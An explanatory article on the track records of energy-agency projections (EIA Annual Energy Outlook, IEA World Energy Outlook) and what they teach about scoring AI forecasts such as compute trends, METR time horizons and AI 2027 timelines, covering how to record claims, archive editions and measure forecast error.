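# Energy Agency Forecast Track Records and Their Lessons for AI Projections

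## What energy agencies and AI forecasters project

Energy agencies publish long-range projections of how much oil, gas, coal and electricity people will produce and use. Two especially widely read series are the *Annual Energy Outlook* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which covers the United States, and the *World Energy Outlook* of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which covers the world. Both agencies date from the 1970s, so many of their old projections can be compared with what later happened.

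People who project progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have a much shorter track record than energy agencies. They estimate how much computing power developers will buy, how well future models will do on tests and when AI will match human experts. Readers have to decide how far to trust these estimates. The energy agencies' record gives some idea of how long-range projections turn out and how hard they are to score fairly.

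### The EIA and the vocabulary of projection

Congress set up the EIA in 1977, after the oil embargo of 1973–74 had left lawmakers short of basic facts about energy supply. Many of them thought this gap had made the crisis worse. Lawson, Holt and Ratner (2020) describe the agency's unusual legal powers in *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. Its head can publish statistics and projections without another official's approval, and energy companies must answer its surveys. The surveys supply the *outcome series* that every track record needs, which is the data that people later take as what actually happened.

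The EIA's latest outlook, the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), came out in April and runs to 2050. Editions usually look 25 to 30 years ahead. The agency produces them with an open-source model of the US energy system, with separate modules for fuel supply, for power generation and other conversion, and for each group of energy users. Analysts enter assumptions about economic growth, oil and gas resources, technology costs and the law, and the model solves for a balance between supply and demand. They then feed the energy results into a separate model of the whole economy and repeat the process until the results of the two models stabilize.

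Members of Congress, state and local governments, companies and trade associations all use the EIA's projections. Lawson and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency must use the EIA's projections of fuel volumes when it runs the federal programme for renewable motor fuels. They also quote an industry leader, a critic of the EIA, who conceded that its forecast "moves markets".

The EIA distinguishes forecasts from projections. A *forecast* states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. The November 2026 edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts, without giving a probability, that the US will generate 4,595 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2027, 1.2% more than in 2026. A *projection* states what would happen if certain assumptions held. In one projection from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, data-centre servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours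 in 2050. The EIA reached that number by assuming, but not predicting, that the stock of AI servers keeps growing exponentially until 2050 and that computing efficiency improves only at its historical pace.

A *scenario*, which the EIA calls a case, is a set of assumptions and the path that follows from them. The 2026 outlook has eleven, including a central *reference case*, which assumes laws and regulations stay as they were in December 2025. Servers use roughly 445 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050 in that case, calculated from the EIA's high-demand figure, which is 84% higher. An *edition* is one dated release, kept as published, so the April 2026 outlook stays a separate item in the record even after a newer one replaces it. The *horizon* is the time between publication and the date being projected, about 24 years for the server figure and about one year for the generation forecast.

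In 2026 the EIA renamed its reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" because readers kept mistaking it for the agency's preferred or most likely outcome. The EIA did not change how it builds the case. The law may add to the confusion, since the statute behind the outlook calls for "forecasts under various assumptions". The EIA meets that requirement with its monthly two-year forecasts and reserves the annual outlook for projections.

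Lawson and colleagues report that many users ignore the distinction, and that some critics think it excuses the agency too easily, because policy and investment decisions rest on the reference case whatever the EIA calls it. Both sides have a point. If Congress extends a tax credit that the reference case assumed would expire, the resulting miss is weak evidence against the model, but a utility that relied on the projection has still built the wrong plant.

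### The IEA and its scenarios

The IEA grew out of the same oil crisis. Seventeen governments founded it in November 1974 to protect oil supplies. It now has 32 member countries, is based in Paris and gathers energy data from more than 180 countries. According to the IEA, the first *World Energy Outlook* appeared in 1977, and it has come out annually since 1998.

The IEA published the newest edition, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, in November 2026. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, ranks the series among the most influential annual accounts of where the global energy system is heading. Even the National Center for Energy Analytics' *the return of realism in global oil forecasts*, which criticizes the agency's oil numbers, lists policymakers, energy companies and investors among the Outlook's users.

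The IEA has no single reference case. Its main scenarios are these:

| Scenario | What the IEA assumes |
|---|---|
| Current Policies | Only policies already in law or in force, with a cautious view of how fast new technology spreads |
| Stated Policies | Also policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet adopted; bare targets do not count |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Whatever it would take to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, worked out backwards from that goal |

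The IEA's projections vary widely by scenario. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of the 2025 World Energy Outlook, has oil demand reaching 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under Current Policies. Under Stated Policies, it levels off at 102 million around 2030 and then slowly declines. World energy demand grows 15% by 2035 under Current Policies and 8% under Stated Policies, but falls under Net Zero. The agency states that none of these scenarios is a forecast.

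Anyone who wants to score the IEA's projections therefore has to choose a scenario first, and the choice can determine the result. Net Zero is a poor test because it describes a route to a target, so a gap between that route and the real world mostly reflects what governments did, not the IEA's skill at projection. The other two scenarios are fairer tests because they start from present conditions and project them forward.

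The IEA also changes its set of scenarios between editions. It brought back Current Policies in 2025 after an absence of some years, following pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. The same edition left out a scenario in which countries fully meet their announced climate pledges. A critic who follows one scenario across twenty years may find that it was dropped or redefined along the way.

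### What AI forecasters project

Research groups and individual forecasters make AI projections, often from indirect public evidence such as chip sales and company accounts, and they project rather different things. Nobody publishes an annual AI outlook based on compulsory company surveys.

Some project the physical inputs. The unit here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total FLOP that a developer spends to train a model:

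training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training × share of the peak actually achieved

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Broadcom's shipments of one chip family, the TPU, were equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so one supplier added a peak capacity of around 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second in three months.

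Epoch AI also tracks total AI chip sales. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This measures only new sales, so to project the stock of chips in use, a forecaster also has to add up past sales and subtract retired hardware. Forecasters also commonly project spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

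Counting FLOP misses improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the FLOP, the same FLOP budget goes three times as far. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. Researchers have to infer that gain, so a projection of effective compute carries the uncertainty of both factors. Useful output can also grow faster than raw compute when running models, as opposed to training them. According to Epoch AI's figures, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 that growth in raw compute does not explain.

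Other forecasters project what models can do. An *AI benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks. Forecasters can project the score that the best model will reach by some date, or the lag between rival models. For instance, in October 2026 the best model with openly downloadable weights matched the level that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

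The *time horizon* turns test results into a more familiar unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gathers software tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each, and records which ones an AI completes. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here *a* and *b* describe the AI. The chance is one half when ln *t* = *a*/*b*, so the 50% time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline numbers from the news outlet The Information: the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

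A tenfold increase in time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability at every length, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who fits one doubling time across both ranges treats these gains as equal.

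The boldest projections are dates, such as the one Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had earlier given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is conditional, like a projection, and anyone scoring it would need to know whether the condition held.

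### How far the comparison holds

Energy and AI forecasting are similar enough to make the energy record useful. Forecasters in both fields repeatedly issue the same kind of claim, and a series of editions can reveal a *bias*, a tendency to miss in the same direction, that a single forecast would not. Both groups also ask people to act long before the outcome is known. The subjects now overlap as well. The EIA assumes in its 2026 outlook that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040, so a mistake about AI can cause a mistake in projected electricity demand.

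Energy use changes far more slowly than AI, though. Total US energy consumption has stayed between 88 and 99 quadrillion British thermal units for about thirty years. Equipment lasts a long time, with a new vehicle staying on the road for 18 to 28 years on average. In the cases where the EIA keeps the strictest vehicle-emission standards, electric models make up about 53% of new car sales by 2032 but only 40% to 46% of the cars on the road in 2050. The top of the thirty-year range for energy consumption is 12.5% above the bottom. Quarterly AI chip sales, which are growing 2.5-fold a year, increase by that percentage in about seven weeks.

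Small mistakes about growth rates lead to larger errors when growth is fast. The EIA's 2026 cases have electricity use growing by between 0.9% and 1.6% a year, so after 25 years the fastest path is 19% above the slowest. If someone projects that AI compute will grow 2.5-fold a year and it only doubles each year, the projection will be about three times the actual level after five years. A 20% error would be serious for national electricity demand but very good for a five-year projection of AI compute, so percentage errors from the two fields should not be compared directly.

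Energy technologies that were young when the projections came out resemble AI more closely. The EIA expects US solar capacity to rise 81%, from 123 gigawatts in 2024 to 223 in 2027. That is slow compared with the growth in AI chips but very fast compared with the growth in total energy use, which is one reason an AI forecaster may learn more from the IEA's much-criticised solar projections than from its oil projections.

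The energy agencies also have a much longer track record. The EIA released a data file with its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) that covers most of its cases since 2005, whereas AI forecasters have at most a few years of editions. The number of editions somewhat overstates how much evidence the energy record provides. The EIA attributes part of its overestimation of energy use to the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and every edition published before such a shock missed it. Twenty errors with the same cause provide much less information than twenty with separate causes. AI forecasters will have results soon, since a claim about 2027 can be checked in a year.

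AI forecasters may lack a consistent measure of progress. METR warns in the full title of its update that the capabilities it tracks "are getting harder to measure", and Faisal reports that the group has added tasks far longer than those in its original set. Energy statisticians also revise their data. For example, the EIA has changed how it converts renewable generation into British thermal units, which leaves gaps between some old projections and the current figures. Analysts can correct for that change by redoing the conversion, but no fixed factor converts a score on one set of tasks into a score on another.

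## Recording what a projection claims

To score a projection, a reviewer has to know exactly what its author claimed. The reviewer first needs to save the edition as it was published, then write down the claim in a form that a stranger could check. The claim needs to be written down before the outcome is known, because a reviewer who does it afterwards can easily, without meaning to, pick the reading that makes the projection look good or bad.

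A link is a poor record of a projection because web pages change. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* online, a detailed story in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. On 22 November they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. They dated the note, which is good practice, but people who read the page only in the first seven months did not see it. Their group, the AI Futures Project, also runs an interactive forecasting model, and the group later changed whose assumptions the model displays by default. Two people who cite the same web address may therefore have seen different forecasts. Keeping a dated copy of the page, the data and the settings avoids this problem.

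### The fields of a record

The table below records one energy projection and one AI projection. The energy projection comes from the central case of the EIA's April 2026 outlook. In the AI projection, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic didn't give the information for several fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outsider's analysis from late 2025, tried to fill them in so that the prediction could be judged true or false.

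| Field | Electric vehicle sales | "Powerful AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Electric share of new light-duty vehicles, in percent | Whether AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, yes or no |
| Scope | United States, whole year | Any developer's best system, released or not |
| Date | Published April 2026, about 2032 | Published March 2025, about early 2027 |
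| Central value | About 53% | Yes, with a probability of about 50% |
| Range | None with a probability attached | None |
| Assumptions | Laws and rules of December 2025 stay in force, including emission standards for model years 2027–2032 | None stated |
| Outcome source | One named count of new sales | Judgement of AI company staff, then public evidence |
| Rule for disputes | Count plug-in hybrids only if the EIA's own figure does; if the standards lapse, also compare with the case that leaves them out | Wrong if AI clearly cannot do this by the start of July 2027 |

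The record-keeper added the last two energy entries. Their detail is useful because the EIA writes in one place that battery-electric models reach 50% of sales by 2032 in most cases, and in another that about 53% of vehicles sold are "electric". Whether the second figure includes plug-in hybrids could determine whether the projection was close.

The AI column involves more guesswork. Anthropic described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is hard to test. Redwood Research translated this into three abilities: automating AI research, automating the remote part of scientific research at almost any one company, and automating most office work that people can do remotely. It would call the prediction clearly false if AI could do none of the three by July 2027. That doesn't settle how to judge the prediction if AI can do only one or two, so the table uses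 only the first ability, which Redwood Research treats as the minimum.

The 50% is also Redwood Research's guess. "We expect" suggests a probability above one half, while "could", which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used elsewhere, suggests a lower one. A miss should count much more heavily against the forecast if Anthropic meant 90% than if it meant 50%.

A quantity that is easy to count can still be a bad one to forecast. Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed, so the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

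Redwood Research gave the "powerful AI" prediction about a 6% chance. It based that estimate partly on a trend that put METR's 50% time horizon at 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the best models have already passed 16 hours. The prediction is still open, but because Redwood Research recorded both the probability and the trend behind it, readers can see before July 2027 that one of its reasons has weakened.

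### Whether a scenario can be wrong

If such a record shows a large miss, the agencies can reply that the scenario was not wrong because nobody predicted it would come true. The EIA, for example, writes that its projections are "not statements of what will happen".

A current-law baseline is useful for showing what a change in policy would do, like the control group in an experiment. The EIA ran its 2026 model with the latest fuel-economy and vehicle-emission standards and again without them. Without them, the US uses 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day in 2050 and buys 9% less electricity. An official deciding whether to keep the standards needs to know that difference. If the EIA had built its central case on a guess about what regulators would do, part of the effect would already be in the baseline and the comparison would understate it. The difference may also be more reliable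 than either projection, because a mistake about population growth, for example, pushes both in the same direction. The IEA defends its own scenarios on similar grounds, as a way to explore what different policy choices would mean for energy security, affordability and sustainability.

Readers use the scenarios as forecasts anyway. BIC Magazine's *EIA Energy Outlook 2026 Signals New Era* reported that electricity consumption "is expected" to grow 0.9% to 1.6% a year, which is the range across the EIA's cases. The IEA revived its Current Policies scenario in 2025. According to Energy Central's *IEA's back to the future policy analysis*, the oil exporters' group OPEC quickly took the results as proof that no peak in oil or gas demand lies ahead, and the IEA replied that the scenario was only one possible pathway.

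The defence is also weaker than it sounds, because a conditional claim can still be false. "If the rules stay as they are, 53% of new vehicles will be electric in 2032" is false if the rules stay and the share is 30%. But a long list of assumptions never holds exactly, so a determined defender could excuse any miss. In the EIA's record, the assumption of unchanged law excuses some misses but not others. The EIA explains that it underestimated renewable power partly because Congress kept extending tax credits that were due to expire, which the assumption covers. It does not cover the EIA's underestimates of US natural gas production, which exceeded the reference case, and in some years even the case with faster resource development, because shale drilling improved more than the EIA had assumed.

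The remedy is to score the assumptions and the model separately:

total miss = (central case − case with the actual policy) + (case with the actual policy − outcome)

As an invented example, suppose the vehicle standards lapse, the EIA's case without them has electric vehicles at 12% of sales in 2032, and the real share is 15%. The central case's 53% would then be 38 points too high. The policy assumption would account for +41 points of that error and the model for −3, so the model would have done rather well even though the central case was far off. The record should include both the policy error and the model error.

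A more thorough evaluator would rerun the old model with the inputs that turned out to be true. This is more practical than it used to be, because the EIA has cut the running time of its open-source model to 11 hours. However, the model can use only the three economic growth paths that a commercial forecasting company supplies, so an evaluator cannot enter the growth that occurred. Where a rerun is impractical, the evaluator has to use the closest published side case instead, which is a good reason to archive the side cases along with the central one.

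### *AI 2027* and its three dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues described their scenario as one of many possible futures, but they did not use the agencies' defence. They also wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy". The scenario can therefore be scored, and two of them have since graded its predictions for 2025. Its headline date has caused a lot of confusion because the group has published three different kinds of date.

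AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, defines three dates a forecast can give for a milestone. The *mode* is the year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive. The *median* is the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. The third is the date the group's model produces when every input is set to its own median.

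Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in that year | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 45%, spread thinly over many years |
| Chance of having arrived by year's end | 20% | 35% | 45% | 55% | – |

The forecast's mode is 2027, and its median is 2030. The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the milestone but gives it only a 20% chance. A journalist who heard the mode last year and the median this year would report a three-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

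Something close to this happened with AI 2027. When the scenario came out, 2027 was its authors' mode for human-level AI, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that moving the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The group released a new model at the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the new model's third kind of date, and mistook the displayed result, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. The medians had moved later, but the newspapers measured the change from the old mode instead of the old medians.

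The authors deserve some of the blame because, as they concede, they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They contacted the newspapers, and the only one that answered denied any error, according to a reply below the clarification. The table meant to clear up the confusion also misled a reader of the AI Futures Project post, who saw 2029 for human-level AI and 2030 for a superhuman coder and asked how the narrower skill could come second. The 2029 date was a mode and the 2030 date was a median.

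The third kind of date can mislead even people who know the other two. For example, a milestone might need two steps in sequence, each with an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. Each step's median is one year, so a model with median inputs gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the median total is six years.

A story that takes the most likely turn at every point has the same flaw. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option would leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about two thirds. The authors tried to avoid a story that was too normal, and Lifland suspects they should have included more surprises. They also chose some details they thought improbable,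 such as the AIs' particular goals, to which Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20%. A list of the scenario's claims therefore needs a probability beside each one, or an evaluator will count as failures many things that the authors never expected to happen.

The group's recent dates also assume no deliberate slowdown, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as going as fast as is technically feasible. As with the EIA's current-law rule, if governments or companies do slow AI development, an evaluator will need a version of the forecast that includes the slowdown to separate its effect from the forecast's other errors.

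### Keeping every edition

The best existing model for an archive is the data file of past cases that the EIA released in March 2026. Earlier reviews had concentrated on the reference case, so outsiders could measure its error but could not easily check whether actual outcomes had fallen between the high and low cases. The EIA notes that it extracted the data in August 2025 and converted all prices to 2012 dollars. Readers need these details because statisticians revise old figures, so a later download may give different errors.

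The layout is simple enough to copy. EIA's *dash-benchmark* (2024), the code for viewing an earlier version of the file, labels the data by edition, case and year. It stores outcomes as another case, called "Actual", with values from the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review*. Because projections and outcomes are in the same table, anyone can compute an error by subtracting one row from another. The code also gives the reference cases of different editions a common name, so users can follow them across twenty years.

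The file does not replace the original editions. A single outlook produces more than 16,000 data series, and the 2024 version of the file had about 30 of them, which the EIA chose itself. Electric vehicle sales and data-centre servers were not included, so anyone who wants to score the projection in the table above will have to save the EIA's full tables. Two outside groups, PEDP and EDGI, maintain a copy of the agency's code, according to Data Rescue Project's catalogue entry *EIA GitHub organization repositories*. But old projections attract little interest. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)*, the guide to an independent energy database, says the database starts with the 2023 edition because each release brings fresh projections, and it refers readers who want older ones to the EIA.

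AI forecasters' records are less complete. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, but the two had to piece much of it together from old posts and memory. They found no numbers for Kokotajlo before 2018, and they inferred his 2018 median, "something like 2070", from a 30% probability he had given for 2040. Where either of them had named only a year, they assumed the middle of it. Lifland writes that he forgets why he made two of his changes. Keeping a file with one row for each edition, milestone and type of date, plus a sentence explaining any change, would have taken a few minutes per forecast.

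## Measuring error: the US Energy Information Administration's reviews

Even after the editions are saved and the claims written down, measuring error takes more than subtraction, because a correctly calculated figure can give the wrong impression. The EIA has reviewed the errors in its own *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1996. Anyone planning to score AI projections can copy much of what these reviews do and learn from the figures in them that mislead.

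### Thirty years of self-review

Scott Sitzer, who ran the EIA's division for energy supply and conversion, wrote the agency's first review for *Issues in Midterm Analysis and Forecasting 1996*. It compared projections of 16 quantities, from total energy consumption to oil prices, with actual outcomes. Two years later, Holte and Reiser's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* explained that the agency reviews its projections because many readers treat them as forecasts, so both readers and modellers need to know how accurate they are. The reviews also led to changes. For example, after they showed that the EIA had projected natural gas prices too high, the agency revised its assumptions about how much gas the country had.

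The explanations soon became repetitive. In 2000 Holte reused the previous year's text unchanged because the reasons for the misses hardly changed from year to year. Some of the misses came from deliberate choices, such as assuming that laws would stay the same, but the repetition still shows that measuring an error every year doesn't remove it.

The EIA still called its review a "Forecast Evaluation" in 2003, but by 2006 it had renamed it the *Retrospective Review*, which fits the agency's insistence that it publishes projections rather than forecasts. By the time of the *Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) Retrospective Review* (2020), it was publishing one every two years. The next, *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), is the fullest of the series. For each quantity, it has a table showing every edition's projection for every year, the actual outcome and the percentage error.

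The following edition came out three and a half years later, in March 2026. In it, the EIA replaced the error tables with charts and explanations, and gave the date of the next release as "TBD". The charts are easier to understand than a page of percentages, and readers now also have the data file of past cases. But the agency no longer publishes an average error, a count of how often it projected too high, or a table of how widely errors spread at each horizon. The 2022 tables also went back to the 1994 outlook, eleven years further back than the data file.

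The EIA's reviews are harder to compare without the old summary table. In 2022, for example, the agency reported that 42.2% of its projections of the inflation-adjusted coal price had been too high, so it had more often projected too low. In 2026 it wrote that coal prices had generally been lower than projected. Both statements may be right, since they cover different editions and years, but readers now have to do the calculation themselves to find out. The agency already has the numbers it needs to print the old table beside the new charts.

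### The basic calculation

The EIA's main measure is the average *absolute percentage error*, the size of the miss as a share of the outcome, ignoring its direction:

absolute percentage error = |projected − outcome| ÷ |outcome| × 100

The EIA gives a hypothetical example in which the outcome for 2010 was 10 and three editions had projected 11, 12 and 13. The errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and their average is 20%.

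If the first projection had been 9 instead of 11, the average would still be 20%, although the projections would no longer all be too high. The EIA therefore also reported the share of projections that exceeded the outcome, which is 100% in its example and two thirds in the altered one. With enough projections, an unbiased series should have a share near 50%. These are some of the 2022 results:

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share overestimated |
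|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Natural gas generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Natural gas price for power plants, inflation-adjusted | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Petroleum net imports | 487.5% | 73.5% |

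The generation figures start with the 2007 outlook and the others with the 1994 outlook, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, some biases are clear. The EIA projected too much coal generation in 133 of 136 cases and too little solar generation in 109 of 136.

Less extreme shares are weaker evidence of bias because many of the misses have a common cause. The 81.3% for total energy consumption comes from 396 projections but only 29 years of outcomes, and 2020 alone contributed 23 overestimates. The EIA cautioned that it would need formal statistical tests to confirm a bias.

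A share near 50% can also hide long runs of misses in one direction. The share for natural gas prices is 57.8%, but 12 of the 13 editions that projected a price for 2005 were too low, and all 24 that projected one for 2020 were too high.

Only 11 of the EIA's 136 projections of natural gas generation were too high, but the agency wrote in 2022 that its projections had been higher than the outcomes by about 19.8%. That figure is an average of absolute errors, which has no direction, and the EIA seems to have added the wrong one. A sentence or two earlier, it had correctly listed gas among the sources it had mostly underestimated. Someone who read only the incorrect sentence would adjust the next projection downwards and make it less accurate.

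Printing a signed average as well would make this mistake harder to make. In the altered example, the projections of 9, 12 and 13 have signed errors of −10%, +20% and +30%, which average +13.3%.

### Outcomes close to zero

The error for petroleum net imports is as high as 487.5% mostly because the calculation divides by a small number. Net imports (imports minus exports) fell from 4,580 million barrels in 2005 to 244 million in 2019, and then below zero as the United States became a net exporter.

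In its 2003 outlook, the EIA projected net imports of 4,766 million barrels for 2009. Actual net imports were 3,528 million barrels, an error of 1,238 million barrels, or 35%. In its 2022 outlook, it put net imports for 2021 at −81 million barrels, and the actual figure was −60 million. That error was also 35%, but it amounted to only 21 million barrels.

The average percentage error can rise while the projections get closer to the outcome. Across all editions, the average miss fell by almost a quarter, from 3,740 million barrels for 2020 to 2,874 million for 2021. The average percentage error tripled, from 1,609% to 4,796%, because the outcome had moved closer to zero, from −232 million barrels to −60 million.

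A negative outcome also reverses the sign of the calculated error. If the EIA projects imports of 296 million barrels and the outcome is −60 million, the projection is too high, but dividing the difference by a negative number makes it look too low. This affected all 44 projections for 2020 and 2021. Correcting the signs raises the share of overestimates from 73.5% to 83%, almost exactly what the EIA reported in 2020, before any outcome was negative.

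The simplest remedy is to report the miss in barrels. If readers want a percentage, the reviewer can divide by something that stays well above zero, such as total US petroleum consumption. The average miss then falls from 56% of consumption in 2020 to 40% in 2021, which matches what happened. AI forecasters would have the same problem if they projected the lag between two rival models, since a lag can fall to zero or change sign.

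### Comparing one review with the next

Holte and Reiser reported an average error of 1.7% for total energy consumption in 1998. The figure was 6.8% in 2014 and 9.2% in 2022. This increase does not show that the EIA became five times worse at forecasting.

Each of these averages combines projections for every horizon, from a year that had already ended when the outlook came out to more than twenty years ahead. As the archive ages, reviewers can check more long-range projections, which usually have larger errors. Holte and Reiser had already noticed that the latest years in their data had some of the largest errors, because those years had many of the oldest projections.

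Pooling errors across forecast horizons can hide large differences, as it does for coal generation. In the 2022 tables, the average error is 2.2% for the first year of each outlook, 42% five years after the first year and 102% ten years after it. The pooled figure of 48.8% is therefore about 47 percentage points too high for the first year and about 53 points too low for ten years later.

This complicates an obvious question, which is whether two decades of reviews reduced the bias. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014) has 25 measures in common with the 2022 edition. Here are six of them:

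| Quantity | Average error, 2014 | Average error, 2022 | Share overestimated, 2014 | Share overestimated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 6.8% | 9.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Industrial energy use | 11.3% | 11.2% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| Electricity sales | 4.9% | 7.4% | 53.8% | 70.5% |
| Coal consumption | 10.8% | 36.0% | 66.7% | 79.8% |
| Crude oil production | 8.1% | 19.4% | 51.1% | 31.6% |
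| Natural gas price, inflation-adjusted | 29.5% | 46.9% | 28.9% | 57.8% |

The average error rose for 20 of the 25 measures, probably in part because the horizons were longer. The share of projections that were too high moved closer to 50% for 13 measures and further away for 12, which is roughly what chance would produce. Of the 13, seven are prices and two are net imports of petroleum and gas. Negative outcomes make the signs of the errors unreliable for those two import measures.

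A fairer test holds the horizon fixed. The 2022 tables make this possible, because they show each edition separately. Taking from every outlook its figure for total energy consumption four years after the year in its title gives the following:

| Outlooks | Average absolute error | Number too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | 3.9% | 5 of 8 |
| 2002–2009 | 9.7% | 8 of 8 |
| 2010–2017 | 2.6% | 6 of 8 |

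On this test the EIA's forecasts got much worse and then much better. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning, partly because each group contains only eight errors. The 2008 financial crisis also affected most of the forecasts in the middle group, although the 2002 outlook was already 9.7% too high for 2006. The pandemic was the only such shock to affect the last group, whose largest error, 8.2%, was for 2020.

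The reviews probably helped the EIA fix particular assumptions, but the record does not show that they reduced bias in general. The 2008 *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* credits such reviews with helping to reveal that early outlooks had assumed much slower technological progress than occurred. The EIA had switched to a model with more technological detail for the 1994 outlook. When it compared that model's outlooks with all outlooks since 1982, the average error was smaller for 13 of 21 measures, but the share of projections that were too high was closer to 50% for only 8. The smaller errors may overstate the new model's improvement, because many of its projections had had little time to go wrong.

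Data revisions can also change the measured error of an old projection. The EIA's 2016 outlook put US economic growth in 2015 at 2.18%. The 2020 review listed actual growth as 3.08%, a miss of 0.9 percentage points. By the 2022 review, statisticians had lowered actual growth to 2.71%, which reduced the miss to 0.5 points. The agency's record of its own projections can change as well. One review listed the 2017 outlook's figure for 2016 growth as 2.07%, and the next listed it as 1.55%. A reviewer should therefore archive the outcome series too, and recalculate old errors with the same data used for new ones before comparing them.

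### Errors that cancel

A projected total can be accurate because errors in its parts offset each other. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, looked for this in EIA forecasts made between 1982 and 1998. Five years ahead, the mean error for total energy consumption was 0.1%, but the forecasts for industry were on average 5.9% too high and those for transport 4.5% too low. Winebrake and Sakva also found no evidence that the forecasts for any sector had improved over two decades.

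Their 0.1% is a signed average, so here too overestimates in some years cancel underestimates in others. It means that the forecasts had almost no overall bias, not that they typically missed by only 0.1%.

Holte and Reiser cite the EIA's 1982 outlook, in which the agency projected that the US would use 16.99 million barrels of petroleum a day in 1990. The country used exactly that amount, but the projection for transport was 2.5 million barrels too low. It was offset by projections that were too high for power plants (by about 1.2 million barrels), industry (1.0 million), and homes and businesses (0.6 million). (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.) The EIA had expected much less driving and much more oil burned for heat and electricity.

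In its 2012 outlook, the EIA projected electricity sales for 2021 only 4.0% too high, a good result nine years ahead. But its projection for coal generation was 88.8% too high, while its projections for gas, wind and solar were 29.3%, 59.2% and 85.3% too low. Because the model has to match total generation to demand, projecting too much coal left less room for other sources.

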